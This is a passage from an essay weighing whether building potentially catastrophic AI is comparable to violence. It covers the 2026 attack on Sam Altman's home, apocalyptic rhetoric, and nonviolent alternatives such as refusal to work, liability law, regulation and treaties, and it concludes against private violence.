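| Bill, about to fire | Yes | Yes, if nothing milder works | Yes |
| Retired war criminal | Yes | No | No, the harm is done |
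| Official who steals the fund | Yes | No, the police can arrest him | No need to ask |
| AI company | Disputed | No | No |

The war criminal is the clearest counterexample to line 1. He committed some of the worst violence there is, but a nurse who recognises him still may not attack him and should call the police instead. If real violence doesn't always permit force in return, then something merely comparable to violence doesn't either.

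### Why force belongs to the law

The four conditions leave open who should judge whether a case meets them. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people judge badly in their own cases, because they favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly. He thought they set up governments partly to remedy this. He still allowed a man to kill a robber who attacks him on the road, but only because the law can't protect him in time. The Model Penal Code similarly permits defensive force only when the defender believes it is immediately necessary to protect against unlawful force "on the present occasion".

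Governments have had years to consider AI. A government that has heard the warnings and not acted on them has disagreed with them, perhaps foolishly. Citizens who think it has done too little have lost a political argument, and they are not in the position of someone alone on a road with a robber, who has no time to turn to the law.

Yudkowsky adds that lawful force, when it works well, is predictable and avoidable. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will arrest them for not paying. Private violence comes from an unknown number of people with unknown rules, so nobody can be sure of avoiding it. He wants Sam Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else and to have no other violence to fear.

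A commenter below his essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the country's rules. That may be right about the 1640s, but Parliament was an old public institution that could raise taxes and make laws, so its example hardly supports one man acting on his own judgement in a country with elections and courts. The war was also a terrible way to settle the question, since by some estimates it killed a larger share of England's people than the First World War did.

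### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Prosecutors allege that the same man then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at the headquarters. *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail* (Gold, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the state charges include attempting to murder both Altman and a security guard at the house. Such an attack can easily endanger people who, like the guard, have no part in the dispute.

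The suspect pleaded not guilty in May. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defence was not currently seeking to move the case into mental health treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, but news outlets do not seem to have reported what happened there.

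Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said the suspect had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over two years but had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence.

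### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Some critics blamed the warnings themselves for anti-tech violence. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect the end of the world become readier to accept extreme measures, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. She points to the Islamic State, to the anti-technology bomber Ted Kaczynski, and to the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She wants companies to describe the risks soberly, not to hide them. She observes that much of the apocalyptic language comes from the heads of AI companies, including Altman.

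Frightening language plausibly affects a few unstable people. But Abrams relies on parallels and individual cases, and a poll she cites herself suggests that the effect is very weak. In that 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of these people, around 100 million adults, attack anyone.

Yudkowsky replies that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, and do. He thinks society can't limit what everyone else may discuss because a disturbed person might react badly, least of all when the subject might endanger everyone's life. People in 1945 feared that nuclear weapons would spread and eventually destroy their cities. They didn't prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines, and their warnings helped produce treaties.

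Mowshowitz defends the warnings too, but he concedes more about wording. He thinks people should stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they believe these statements are accurate. He thinks they can still say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a claim about cause and effect rather than an accusation of murder.

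This advice is somewhat hard to reconcile with the comparison, which is about moral blame and uses the word "violence". Philosophers can hardly test the claim without stating it. But stating a claim about an act, with reasons and exceptions, is quite different from using a slogan about a named person. "Murderer" is also inaccurate for a builder who intends no harm and has killed nobody, so people can avoid that word without weakening the comparison.

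### Whether "it wouldn't work" is enough

The forum essay against violence lists about eighteen ways violence would backfire but never says that attacking people is wrong. Yudkowsky also spends most of his essay on whether violence would work. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't help however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

Some readers found the argument that violence wouldn't work chilling. They complained that someone who rejects violence only because it fails would presumably support it if it worked. Mowshowitz calls this complaint perhaps the worst argument of all. He says people explain why violence wouldn't work because that isn't obvious, whereas nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. He also says it would be wrong even if it worked.

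He is right that leaving out a reason doesn't mean rejecting it. A doctor who tells a patient that a stolen drug won't help him isn't recommending theft whenever the drug works. The practical argument may also persuade someone who is no longer moved by the moral one. But the complaint is correct that a non-violence norm has to hold even for someone who thinks he has found the one case where violence would succeed. A list of bad effects only gives him claims to dispute. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the puppy example is too easy, since nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker thinks his target is part of the problem. Yudkowsky's older rule, that people should not murder even for the good of the tribe, addresses that attacker better than the puppy example does.

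The evidence on effectiveness is also weaker than either writer suggests. Yudkowsky says statistics show that non-violent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which found that 53% of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. But most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier, which is very different from getting an industry regulated.

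*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then said how they felt about the protesters' cause. Non-violent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a small effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 of a standard deviation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12, so the experiments don't establish whether violence harms a cause. They also measured how people felt just after reading, not whether a parliament later acted. Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence may be true of AI, but these results don't establish it. This is another reason the case against violence shouldn't depend on effectiveness alone.

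### Blame and stigma

Many responses to builders use no force, and the less a response harms its target, the less its supporters have to prove. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for one such response, moral stigma, in a 2023 forum essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*. He argued that if the public came to see work on advanced AI as shameful, companies would struggle to attract talented staff and investors. He thought stigma could act faster than legislation and spread across borders.

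Stigma has worked in other sciences. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, scientists around the world condemned him within days. He lost his university post, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But his colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, and AI researchers are far from agreeing about the danger of AI. If only the people who fear AI treat the work as shameful, the employees most likely to resign are those who share that fear, and the companies will keep the staff who worry least.

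Stigma is also a crude punishment. It comes without a hearing, it can fall as heavily on a junior engineer as on the executive who decides what to build, and it may punish people for being candid. These objections are weaker when a company is blamed for something specific, such as releasing a model without the promised tests. The company can answer that charge, or avoid it by doing the tests, but it can't do much about a general accusation of being evil.

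### Refusing to work

Serious doubt about a technology's safety is reason enough to refuse to build it. Nobody owes an AI company their labour, so someone who refuses doesn't have to prove that the technology is dangerous. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having one. His departure didn't delay the American bomb, but he spent the next half-century campaigning against nuclear weapons, work for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

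Workers who refuse together can achieve more than one who refuses alone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. That outcome fits Yudkowsky's view of AI researchers who resign, though he leaves open whether it excuses those who stay.

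### Liability

Courts usually deal with dangerous activities by making people pay for the damage afterwards. Since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, English law has sometimes required payment even from people who took reasonable care. American law has a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Like Nozick's compensation, payment after the damage can't work for extinction.

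It is also hard to persuade a court to stop an activity because of a risk that has not yet caused harm. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, and they lost. One of them appealed, and in 2010 the appeals court held that he had no standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the first problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make companies pay extra when a small accident shows that they risked a much larger one. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of damage in the kind of accident that, one time in a hundred, would have caused a $100 billion disaster. No company could pay for the disaster, so a court would add its expected cost, about $1 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. This would give builders a reason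 to care about pure risks without anyone having to call those risks violence. But a court would still have to estimate that probability, and a company would pay nothing in advance for a disaster that came without a smaller accident first.

Governments have sometimes limited companies' liability for catastrophes. In 1957 the United States capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after a major accident, because few firms would build reactors without a cap. A company's refusal to build unless someone else bears the cost of such an accident suggests that it takes the possibility seriously.

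### Regulation and treaties

Governments can regulate a technology before it causes any harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges them to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and the right to life together. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They accept that scientists disagree about the size of the extinction risk, and they think existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, don't directly address it.

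The argument fits premise 3 well because it doesn't need an exact probability. Its first step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and in a 1998 case about beef hormones the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein raised a different objection, that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option because regulation has dangers of its own. Bostrom could say that a ban on superintelligence risks irreversible harm to everyone who will die without the technology. The reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed, but that doesn't help the people who die while the ban is in force.

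Even if states have this duty, it is not evidence that builders are like attackers, because states must also protect people from floods and epidemics, which are not attacks. A government can therefore regulate AI strictly even if it rejects the comparison.

A national law would not be enough if a careless company abroad could cause the same disaster. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. Opponents say this would take a world dictatorship. He answers that people once said the same about nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and no world government was needed to stop the rest. That precedent is encouraging, but companies hope to earn billions by selling AI to the public, an incentive that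 never existed for nuclear weapons, and the world had already seen an atomic bomb destroy Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky says that if a country built a forbidden data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members should destroy it with conventional weapons. Supporting such a strike differs from supporting private attacks, because the rule would be public, states would agree to it in advance, and any country could avoid being struck by obeying. Some opponents are therefore wrong to equate the two. But the strike would still be violence on Coady's definition, as a police marksman's shot is, and it could start a war. Yudkowsky considers a strike on North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear bombs, and judges that it probably wouldn't retaliate with them. His policy would therefore expose millions of Koreans and their neighbours to a small chance of mass death without their agreement. It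 may be justified if it prevents a larger risk to the same people, but he would have to show this with evidence, as he rightly expects builders to do.
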